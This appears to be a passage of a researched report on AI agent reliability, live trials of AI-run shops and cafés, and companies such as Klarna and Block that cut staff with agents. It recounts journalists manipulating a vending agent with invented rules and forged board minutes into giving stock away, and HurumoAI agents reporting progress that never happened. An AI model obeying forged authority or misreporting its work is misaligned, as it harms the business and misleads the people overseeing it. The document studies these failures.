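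Ord has since dropped the assumption and now thinks that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that the horizon curve can't show this, because it mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and an agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard ones and 100 hours on the easy ones. Its failure rate never changes within a task. It will complete 75% of one-hour tasks, 47.1% of nine-hour tasks and 46.7% of ten-hour tasks. It seems to fail rarely in the tenth hour only because nearly all the tasks it still completes are easy.

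Zhao gave two openly available models two versions of a problem, one twice as long as the other, in which a program could check each step. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the same opening steps in the longer version. The longer lists in its instructions seemed to be the largest cause. A step may thus become harder for an agent when it is part of a bigger job, at least on an artificial problem like this one.

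*Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models on tasks of four lengths. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, and was 52.1% on very long ones. At a constant failure rate, the models would have completed about 34% of tasks four times as long as the short ones, so on average they did better than a constant rate predicts. But averaging over strong and weak models has the same flaw as averaging over easy and hard tasks. Some weaker models did worse than predicted. Qwen3 30B, for instance, completed 22% of long tasks, compared with the 33% predicted from its short-task score. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that the risk of failure per step grew during long runs, and recommends planning for less than a constant rate would allow.

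If you know only how long a task takes, METR's curve across tasks is the better guide, and 21 minutes is probably too optimistic. The best time to check an agent's work depends on how the risk of failure changes during the task. If agents become less reliable as they go on, a company should divide long jobs and check the work partway through. If most failures come early, one check soon after the start would catch more of them.

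### Running the same task twice

You can't tell from a success rate whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Suppose two agents each handle 90% of the retailer's refunds correctly. The first fails on every refund in foreign currency, which make up a tenth of the total, while the second fails at random. The retailer can send foreign-currency refunds to a person and trust the first agent with the rest, but it can't do this with the second agent because any refund could contain a mistake.

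*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, treats this consistency as separate from average success and divides it into three parts. Outcome consistency is whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail. Trajectory consistency is whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order. Resource consistency is whether the attempts cost about the same. An agent could approve the right refunds every time but take different steps each time, which would make it hard for an auditor to establish how the company reached a decision. Its costs could also vary, which would make it hard to budget for.

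When agents repeat one of METR's tasks, they usually get the same result each time. Zhao reports that, in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. This is encouraging for a lean-team company, because it can learn from experience which jobs to keep for people. But retrying is often useless, because once an agent has failed a task, its chance of succeeding on a second attempt is lower than its average success rate.

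### From separate tasks to a job

All these tests show rapid improvement. The trend is good evidence that agents will complete more self-contained tasks each year, especially where a program can check the result, but weaker evidence about work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes how models did on METR's new open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, but it rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

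Even if agents reach a time horizon of a month or a year, they may not be able to do whole jobs, because they could still fail at a small task that a job requires every day. METR's estimates come from software and research tasks, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) stresses that AI's abilities vary greatly from one type of task to another. The time-horizon method fails altogether on the Remote Labor Index, where agents can finish some digital art that would take a person hours but can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

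The samples also leave out much of what a company does. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, direct contact with clients and anything whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. At the furniture retailer, that excludes the work of the ten people who answer customers, the twenty in the warehouse and a good part of the marketing. It leaves work such as product pictures and advertising videos, which the retailer may already buy from freelancers. So 15.8% doesn't estimate the share of the retailer's work that agents could do. That share might well be higher, because agents are better at text than at video, and answering customers and keeping the books mostly involve text.

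In the tests, somebody has already decided that the work needs doing, written the brief and collected the files. An employee often has to do all of that first. A buyer at the retailer, for example, has to notice in January that last year's best-selling bench has no supplier for the spring, find out why, and remember in March what the new supplier promised. An agent might do each of these things well when asked, but the retailer would still need a person who knew when to ask. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its own employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

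## Live trials in which AI runs a shop or a café

In a live trial, an AI agent runs a real business with real money and without instructions for each task. It has to detect problems itself, such as chips running out or a price that makes no sense. Andon Labs, the startup behind the Vending-Bench simulation, ran or equipped most of the trials described here, so much of the evidence depends on one small company.

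### Project Vend, phase one

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its email tool couldn't send messages to the outside world. Andon's staff secretly played the wholesaler and restocked the shop when the agent asked.

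Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused orders for dangerous items. But it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of cubes and offered them for less than it had paid.

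Claudius also offered Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. A 25% discount removes all the profit on an item priced a third above cost. When someone pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it brought them back within days. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.

The shop lost money overall, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a shop. Claudius also behaved oddly, as the Vending-Bench agent had when it tried to contact the FBI. For about a day, it wrote as if it were a person, promised to make deliveries in a blue blazer and sent worried emails to Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. Anthropic blamed many of the ordinary mistakes on missing tools and weak instructions, which it could change.

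### Phase two and the AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to offices in New York and London. Claudius now had customer records, a browser for comparing suppliers and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before ordering. It still had to go through a person for every purchase because it couldn't pay for anything itself.

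Anthropic also added two agents. One, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise. The other, Seymour Cash, was the chief executive, responsible for setting targets and approving financial decisions. After Cash arrived, there were about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The fall in discounts makes Cash look stricter than it was, because a refund gives up the whole price and a discount only part of it. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many.

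Cash was also unreliable with figures. In one message, it gave a sales target of $15,000, sales so far of $2,649.20 and a gap of $12,287.25, which is about $64 too small. On some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence".

Weeks with a loss still became rare. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Customers then paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic also credits the tools themselves, better instructions and the clear division of work between Claudius and Clothius. It doesn't credit Cash, the shop's chief executive, and suspects the shop may have made money in spite of it. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. An AI checker that shares an agent's misunderstandings is less likely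 to catch the mistakes they cause.

Nobody can tell from this how much the newer models contributed, because the tools and instructions changed over the same months. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also begun to tire of haggling.

Employees still found ways to get Claudius into trouble. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague stepped in both times, so office staff were providing legal advice as well as making deliveries and stocking shelves.

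### The newsroom machine

Anthropic then looked for tougher customers and, in mid-November 2025, lent a machine to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern, who stocked it and logged its contents by hand, wrote an account that To Vima reprinted. The machine had no sensors or locks, so Claudius's only information was what people told it.

The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7, the model from phase one. It followed its rules while only a few people could message it, but did so less reliably once nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One journalist persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it then declared a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and every price dropped to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it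 was more than $1,000 in the red. Stern's team returned the PlayStation, which may be why the headline on the AI Incident Database's copy of the article mentions a loss of only hundreds of dollars.

After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and brought in Seymour Cash. This version turned down requests for lower prices and special orders until the reporter with the Soviet story came back with forged documents stating that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the staff and that its board had suspended Cash's powers. Cash argued at first but then accepted the suspension, and everything was free again.

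Forging board minutes takes more effort than inventing a rule, so the second version was probably somewhat harder to fool, but the result was the same. Anthropic and Andon thought Claudius might have lost track of its instructions as the conversation filled its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Anthropic also said this version of Claude had fewer safeguards than the one it sells. A real shop would rarely face 70 professional interviewers with time to spare, but people could profit from fooling a widely used agent.

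### A startup staffed by agents

In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a trial of AI in office work rather than in a shop. All his colleagues, including the chief executive, were AI agents. They could email, use Slack and make phone calls, and each had a document that served as its memory. Ratliff wrote about the company in Wired in November 2025.

The agent in charge of technology gave Ratliff progress reports on user tests and mobile app speed improvements that had never happened. When an agent made something up, the claim went into its memory document, and the agent then treated it as fact. The agents mostly did nothing until prompted, and then had trouble stopping. When Ratliff joked that their talk about hiking sounded like a company retreat, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning one and used up the $30 of credit he had bought. When he asked them to stop, they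 replied with more messages.

In about three months the company built a working prototype, a website where an agent wastes time on the internet for the user. Ratliff had help from a Stanford student, who wrote software that limited how much each agent could say in a meeting. People imposed this limit on the agents, as they did the rule about checking prices in Project Vend.

### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a full-sized shop, signing a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighborhood. The company gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, a budget of $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and the goal of making a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff, as Stan reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Luna monitors the shop through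 security cameras and deals with people by email and phone. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders told Good Morning America that in the first weeks Luna spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth, and that the rent was around $7,500 a month. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the balance later fell to $61,200. By September it was about $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

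Those figures probably understate the loss. The balance had fallen by $38,800, to $61,200, but four months' rent and the first stock order come to $45,000. Sales can't have made up the difference if they didn't even pay for the AI. So the balance almost certainly leaves out some costs, perhaps the rent, the wages or the computing.

The SFGate reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. It sold board games, soap dispensers, random paperbacks and very few snacks. To buy a can of Olipop soda, he had to order by telephone from Luna, which told him it didn't sell lollipops. A clerk was standing at the counter but wasn't allowed to take the order.

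That clerk told IEEE Spectrum "it's almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back, because that would leave nobody watching the sales floor. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Even so, he called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off. Ynet reports that other employees described working for an AI as "nauseating" and "disgusting".

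### The dismissal

In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook that required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal for further lateness. But according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the handbook was no longer in Luna's memory. For months Luna gave informal warnings and arranged extra training instead. The employee had also gone out to buy snacks on the company card after Luna withdrew its permission, according to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026).

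Andon's staff eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and to consider whether the employee was right for the job. Luna first recommended a formal warning and then dismissal. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed the interview and may not have been qualified.

Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human manager would have acted much sooner. When the company replayed the case with other models, it found that the most advanced ones would also have dismissed the employee, while weaker ones were more hesitant. Newer models may be more decisive, but a manager also has to remember the policy without being prompted.

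Andon says that people intervene only when Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision. But Andon also intervened when Luna tolerated lateness, which is neither illegal nor unethical, so Andon Market would fail the test for a zero-person company. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 according to Stan, and on Opus 4.8 according to The Star. They could both be right if Andon upgraded Luna during the trial.

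### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, run by an AI agent called Mona that used Google's Gemini. Mona had about $21,000 and instructions to run a profitable, friendly café and work out the rest. It arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor tables, opened accounts with bakeries and advertised for staff on LinkedIn, as Landymore recounts in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). One barista thought the advertisement was a joke because it appeared on April 1, but he got the job after a 30-minute interview with Mona.

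The daily ordering went badly. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove and, when the staff objected, suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them, according to the post Willison quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. It ordered too much bread on some days and ordered too late on others, when the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

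Andon's Hanna Petersson thinks Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fit in its context window. The barista told The Express Tribune (2026) that Mona also forgot his holiday requests, messaged him at night and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself, though he said the pay was good. Petersson said Andon would have stepped in if the pay hadn't been good.

By early May the café had sold about $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) notes that much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so the early losses are weak evidence of how well the café was run. Over the first two months, it paid suppliers about $15,000 and made $9,000 in sales. If $5,700 of those sales came before early May, trade slowed considerably afterwards.

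The café had 50 to 80 curious visitors a day in its first week. Tuutti reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) that by November it had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many days the computing for Mona cost at least as much as the café took in. If a typical purchase is $8, nine bring in $72, which wouldn't cover a barista's wages for the day. Andon has changed the model behind Mona since the opening, so the café's results can't be attributed to any single model.

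### Memory, gullibility, demand and strategy

Most of these failures fall into four groups, and newer models have reduced some of them more than others.

| Failure | Examples | Change with newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Luna's lost handbook; Mona's repeated orders | Still common in 2026 |
| Gullibility | Claudius's discounts and free stock | Less harm from ordinary haggling by late 2025; forged documents still worked |
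| Demand | An empty boutique; under 10 café purchases a day | No sign of improvement |
| Strategy | Metal cubes sold below cost; a poor choice of goods | Better pricing, but no clear improvement in deciding what to sell |

Memory is probably the easiest of these to fix without a better model. An ordinary stock list would have shown Mona how many gloves it had, just as displaying the cost of each item helped Claudius stop selling at a loss. A calendar rule could have alerted Luna to the third late arrival. But somebody has to foresee which facts the agent will need and build the reminder, and that person is doing part of the manager's job. Records can also be false, as with HurumoAI's agents, whose records included events that had never happened. A company would need to check what goes into an agent's memory as well as whether the agent consults it.

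It is less clear whether AI agents have become less gullible since 2025. The accounts of Andon Market and the café describe no giveaways like those in the newsroom, where journalists used forged board minutes to trick the AI, but ordinary customers have less reason to try this.

Low demand would be a problem for any manager. If Andon Market's goods cost it half their selling price, it would need sales of $15,000 a month to pay the rent alone. Perfect scheduling and a perfect memory wouldn't bring in that much business. Low demand also makes the cost of running the AI matter more. In the AutoVend simulation, computing cost a few hundred dollars, which was trivial next to the profit, but an agent that watches a shop's cameras and answers its phone runs up costs even when nobody buys anything.

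A good manager would respond to an empty shop by changing the stock, the prices or even the type of business. Andon's other founder, Axel Backlund, told Good Morning America that Luna can do each basic task, but that "a strategic element" may be missing. Tests on samples of office work can't detect that kind of gap, and simulations can detect it only partly, because their designers have already decided that customers will come.

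### No human-run shop to compare

None of the trials had a control. A person who opened a boutique with the same lease and $100,000 might also have lost $40,000 in five months, since new shops often lose money at first. A person would also have needed a salary. If a manager costs $6,000 a month and computing costs less than $1,000, an agent could make $5,000 worth of extra mistakes each month and still be cheaper. In a fair test, researchers would open several similar shops, assign people to manage half and agents to manage the rest, and compare the accounts after a year. They would also charge each agent-run shop for the time people spent helping the agent. Without a record of those hours, we can't tell how many shops one person could supervise.

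Andon Labs gains from attention whether its shops succeed or fail. Barmann calls Andon Market a marketing tool with no other clear purpose. In September the company invited outsiders to join a waiting list for Pion, its platform for handing whole businesses to agents, so a profitable shop would help sales. But Andon also presents itself as a safety company, and a funny failure brings publicity and supports the case for its research. Reporters also have an incentive to feature failures, because an order for 120 eggs where there is no stove makes a better story than a month of correct milk orders. The anecdotes are therefore good evidence that certain mistakes happen but poor evidence of how often. Anthropic's reports deserve somewhat more trust on this point, since the company sells the model whose losses it described.

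The businesses were also chosen more for study than for profit. Anthropic picked a vending machine because that was the simplest real business it could think of, and put it near a refrigerator of free drinks. Andon Market and the café depend on walk-in customers, but the agent can see the shop only through cameras and can't pick up an object to find out what it is. An agent might do much better with an entirely online business, where it could inspect everything it sells and change the whole range in an afternoon.

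## Companies that have cut or avoided hiring by using agents

Working companies, unlike Andon's shops, can be compared with ordinary competitors. But companies decide for themselves whether to use AI, so those that rely on it most may differ from the rest in other ways. Executives also choose which figures to publish.

### Startups built around AI

Teo (2026) recounts in Newsweek that two Forbes articles in 2026 drew attention to AI-native companies with small staffs. One of the articles discussed *AI-Native Firms*, a study of startups by Kim and Koning (2026). According to a summary by Buteau, the study covered 2,891 companies (Teo says more than 2,900), all of which went through Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024. Y Combinator is a Silicon Valley program that funds and trains new companies.

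Kim and Koning counted a startup as AI-native if it had tagged itself as AI in public listings, as 990 had. They matched 2,233 of the companies to workforce records from January 2025 and measured each company's layers by counting how many of seven seniority levels its employees occupied. They then compared AI-native startups with others from the same industry and years.

| Measure | AI-native startups compared with similar ones |
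|---|---|
| Employees | 25% fewer |
| Levels of seniority | Half a level fewer |
| Managers' share of staff | About 15% lower |
| Entry-level workers' share | About 15% lower |
| Senior workers' share | About 20% higher |
| Engineers' share | 13% higher |

The raw gap in size was much larger, at 69%. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports an average of about 13 workers at the AI startups and 42 at the others. Comparing similar companies removes most of that gap, probably because many AI startups are very young. In a broader sample of American startups with venture funding, the gap was only 12%. If the furniture retailer were 25% smaller than a competitor with 40 employees, it would still have 30, far more than a handful of people directing agents.

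The AI tag also describes what a startup sells, which may have little to do with how it runs itself. Kim and Koning therefore distinguish two ways AI could shrink a company. Employees may use it to do their existing jobs faster, or the company may build it into the product, so that customers get the work directly from the software. The AI startups named tools such as GitHub Copilot in their job advertisements 2.6 times as often as other startups, but startups that named them did not tend to have fewer employees. Startups that built AI into their products employed about ten fewer people than comparable ones. In service industries such as healthcare and media, AI-native companies had about 30% as many employees as their peers.

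Using AI inside a company seems to have made little difference to its size, which doesn't fit well with the prediction that agents will take over a company's own buying, bookkeeping and hiring. But job advertisements are a crude measure of the tools people use, and in January 2025 agents still failed at most office tasks. A count made today might give a different result. It is also hard to separate internal use of AI from the product when a company sells operational work. FazeShift, for example, sells software that handles invoicing and collects payments, and ten people run a service that would once have needed a much larger staff.

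Some software companies served large numbers of customers with small teams before AI agents existed. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012. The AI-native startups' small size may also be partly due to whom they hire. Fortune (2026) reports that they draw more of their staff from prestigious employers and universities, and experienced engineers might need fewer colleagues whatever tools they used. Kim and Koning present their results as correlations and warn that smaller companies need not mean fewer jobs overall.

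### Why revenue per employee misleads

AI startups in the broader sample were valued 76% higher per employee than other startups. That figure reflects investors' hopes during an AI boom, as Buteau points out, and is weak evidence of what the companies produced. The other Forbes article used revenue per employee, which at least requires customers, but outsourcing inflates it, as the case of Medvi showed.

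Fast growth also inflates revenue per employee. Suppose a startup with ten employees increases its monthly sales by the same percentage each month, from $100,000 in January to $1 million in December. Its sales for the year total $4.9 million, or $490,000 per employee. If it multiplies December's sales by twelve, as startups often do, it can announce $1.2 million per employee. Some of the staff it needs to serve its new customers may not have started yet.

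Lists of impressive companies also leave out the failures. If 100 startups hire ten people each, and ten of the startups reach $10 million in revenue while the rest sell nothing, the successful ones average $1 million in revenue per employee, but the average across all 100 startups is $100,000 per employee.

Finally, a company may pay for computing instead of wages. *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* (Walker, 2026) finds that AI-native startups are growing with fewer and fewer employees but spending at least as much as ever, because the cost of running AI models is replacing payroll. For example, two companies might each have $10 million in annual revenue and $4 million in profit. The first pays its 50 employees a total of $5 million and buys $1 million of goods and services from other firms. The second pays its ten employees a total of $1 million and spends $5 million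 on computing and contractors. The second company has five times the revenue per employee but makes no more profit.

Economists prefer to subtract what a company buys from other firms from its revenue before dividing by the number of employees. On that measure, the second company's lead shrinks from five times to just under three, with $500,000 per employee against $180,000. Companies rarely publish enough detail for an outsider to calculate this.

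### Klarna

Klarna, the Swedish payments company best known for letting shoppers buy now and pay later, has probably attracted more attention than any other existing company that credits AI with reducing its staff.

| Date | What happened | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Klarna's valuation collapsed and it laid people off | 7,000 or more, then 5,527 |
| February 2024 | Klarna announced that an AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents | Not given |
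| May 2025 | Its chief executive said cost-cutting had gone too far | About 3,000 |
| Late 2025 | Klarna raised its estimate of the AI's work to 853 full-time staff | About 2,900 |
| February 2026 | Its chief executive forecast fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030 | Under 3,000 |

Sources differ on the size of Klarna's workforce in 2022. *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) gives more than 7,000, while Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* gives 5,527. The figures could both be right at different points in the year, because Klarna announced in May 2022 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff. If so, more than a third of the total reduction came before Klarna could have made much use of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022.

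Klarna had a strong reason to save money at the time, because investors had cut its valuation from $45.6 billion in 2021 to as little as $6.7 billion a year later. According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), it stopped hiring for more than a year and outsourced more of its operations. Klarna says about a fifth of its employees leave each year. At that rate, three years without replacing anyone would have reduced its staff from 5,527 to about 2,830, very close to the number it had at the end of 2025. A hiring freeze alone could therefore have produced the whole fall since 2022. If AI contributed much, it did so by letting Klarna keep growing without replacing the people who left.

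Klarna's customer service claim has little to do with its own payroll. In May 2025 the company still relied on "the few thousand human agents" it paid for through outside firms. When it announced that AI was doing the work of 700 agents, shares in the call center company Teleperformance fell sharply because investors expected companies like it to bear the losses. The figure of 853, which Computer Weekly repeats from the Guardian, is the AI's workload converted into jobs, not a count of people who left.

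Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in May 2025 that the company had focused too much on cost when organizing customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. The change, which many people took as a retreat from AI, was small. Klarna began a trial with two new customer service workers, who worked from home and logged in as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped that such workers would eventually replace the outsourced customer service staff. He still expected Klarna's own staff to shrink to about 2,500 within a year.

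Klarna's productivity gain looks smaller when measured by operating expenses than by headcount. Klarna (2026) reported in February that since the end of 2022 its revenue had grown by 104%, its workforce had fallen by 49%, and its revenue per employee had risen 3.6-fold to $1.24 million. But operating expenses had fallen by only 8%, so revenue per dollar of operating expenses rose about 2.2-fold. Part of the savings went to the remaining employees. If average pay rose by 60%, as Entrepreneur reports, the wage bill fell by only about 16% even though the staff nearly halved.

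Some of the revenue growth also came from business that needs capital more than people. Klarna's installment loans for larger purchases grew by 82% in the second quarter of 2026, and interest made up about a quarter of its revenue, according to its *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). Operating costs were rising again, by 16% in a year, and net income was $9 million on revenue of just over $1 billion. wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026) reports that Klarna made a loss in the third quarter, though a smaller one than a year earlier, and that its forecast disappointed investors. Klarna has shown that a financial company can double its revenue with half the staff, but not yet that this makes the company very profitable, and outsiders can't tell how much of the change required AI.

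Siemiatkowski thinks one group of employees will remain: those who deal with large retailers such as Nike, because these relationships depend on people.

### Block

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, moved much faster. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut its workforce from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He attributed the decision to "intelligence tools" and said that a much smaller team using them "can do more and do it better".

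Klarna could stop shrinking if its service got worse, because it lost people gradually. Block dismissed about four in ten employees at once, so its decision relied largely on a prediction of what the remaining staff would be able to do. Block did have experience with agents, since its engineers were using Goose, an agent it had released in January 2025.

The obvious alternative explanation is that Block had hired too many people. Its annual filings list 3,835 employees at the end of 2019 and nearly 13,000 at the end of 2023, and it had already made several rounds of cuts by 2026. When it dismissed 931 people in March 2025, Dorsey told staff that the aim was not to replace them with AI. AI improved a great deal over the next eleven months, which may be why his explanation changed, but he may also have found AI a more attractive reason to give for continuing to cut.

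Block's gross profit rose from about $1.9 billion in 2019, or $490,000 per employee, to about $10 billion in 2025, or roughly $1 million per employee before the cut. Gross profit is a better measure here than revenue, because Block counts the full price of the bitcoin it sells to customers as revenue. Even after inflation, Block was not overstaffed by its 2019 standard, which weakens the over-hiring explanation. Over-hiring is still possible, because Block had bought the lender Afterpay and expanded Cash App's loans, and lending adds profit without adding many staff.

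Block's shares rose sharply on the news. They would have risen whether investors believed in the AI or simply expected a lower wage bill, so the rise doesn't help to choose between the explanations. It would be more useful to see later evidence, such as whether Block rehires people for the same jobs, spends more on contractors or has more outages. Klarna's chief executive admitted to problems about fourteen months after announcing what its AI assistant could do. A similar interval for Block would end in the spring of 2027.

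The label "AI layoffs" is used loosely. HCAMag's list of companies that cut jobs while adopting AI includes Meta, but the roughly 600 jobs Meta cut were in its own AI division. Employers seldom give AI as the reason for job cuts. Fortune (2026) reported in March that AI accounted for about 8% of the cuts announced in the United States so far that year.

### Twice as much code, and who checked it

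Companies can also use agents to produce more with the people they have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer service software. In June 2025 its head of technology set a target of doubling completed code changes per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI, so the paper treats the results as an upper bound on what a typical company would achieve.

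| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. To estimate how much of the increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among developers whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the original level. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, when everyone's output rose together. AI could have caused that too, for example through better models, but this method can't separate AI's effect from other changes across the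 company. AI therefore increased output by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.1.

The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the extra changes were mostly new features and bug fixes, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in software projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could have been due to chance. A company with twenty years of old software should expect a smaller gain than a startup.

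Code changes per developer doubled, while the total number of code changes rose 3.1-fold, which implies that about 50% more people were contributing code. Some were managers who had gone back to programming. The company did not halve its staff in response to the doubling.

The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to review. They kept up by approving more changes without comment and leaving others to AI. People still commented on about two-thirds more changes, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. A company with a small team faces the same choice when it decides whether to check everything or only a sample.

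So far the company has seen no obvious drop in software quality. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. These are weak tests of quality, because they would miss software that works but is hard to maintain, or a security hole that nobody has found yet.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader sample of AI projects, using public code from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes that had no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. But the gap disappears if each contributor counts equally, so a few very productive people account for it. The contributors whose work has the strongest signs of automation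 now get a human review for fewer than 30% of their changes. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents, so part of the difference between them and other contributors comes from who they are.

Using AI to review code helps with this burden but hasn't removed it, partly because checking the AI's comments also takes time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing, and 89% checked whether comments written by AI were valid.

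### The AI laboratories

The companies that make agents should be the most likely to have agents run most of the company, because their staff are experts, they can use models before anyone else, and much of their work is code, which a program can test. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company added in September, according to Infobae. The amount of code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but Decrypt reported the same month that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it.

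These two percentages are compatible, because a program can write every line of a change that an engineer requested, corrected twice and approved. Only the second percentage bears on how many people a company needs, because it measures who is involved in a change and not just who writes the code. At Google DeepMind, about one change in eight needed no steering or contribution from a person. Those changes are closer to the second claim on the ladder, where agents complete work themselves, than to the first, where they assist.

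In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and AI judges can be too lenient, as the Center for AI Safety found with freelance projects. Anthropic's ratings may be better because they concern work the company knows well, but the rise is more trustworthy than the 26% figure itself.

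METR, the group that measures time horizons, made a more independent assessment in November 2026. After seeing internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because the published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

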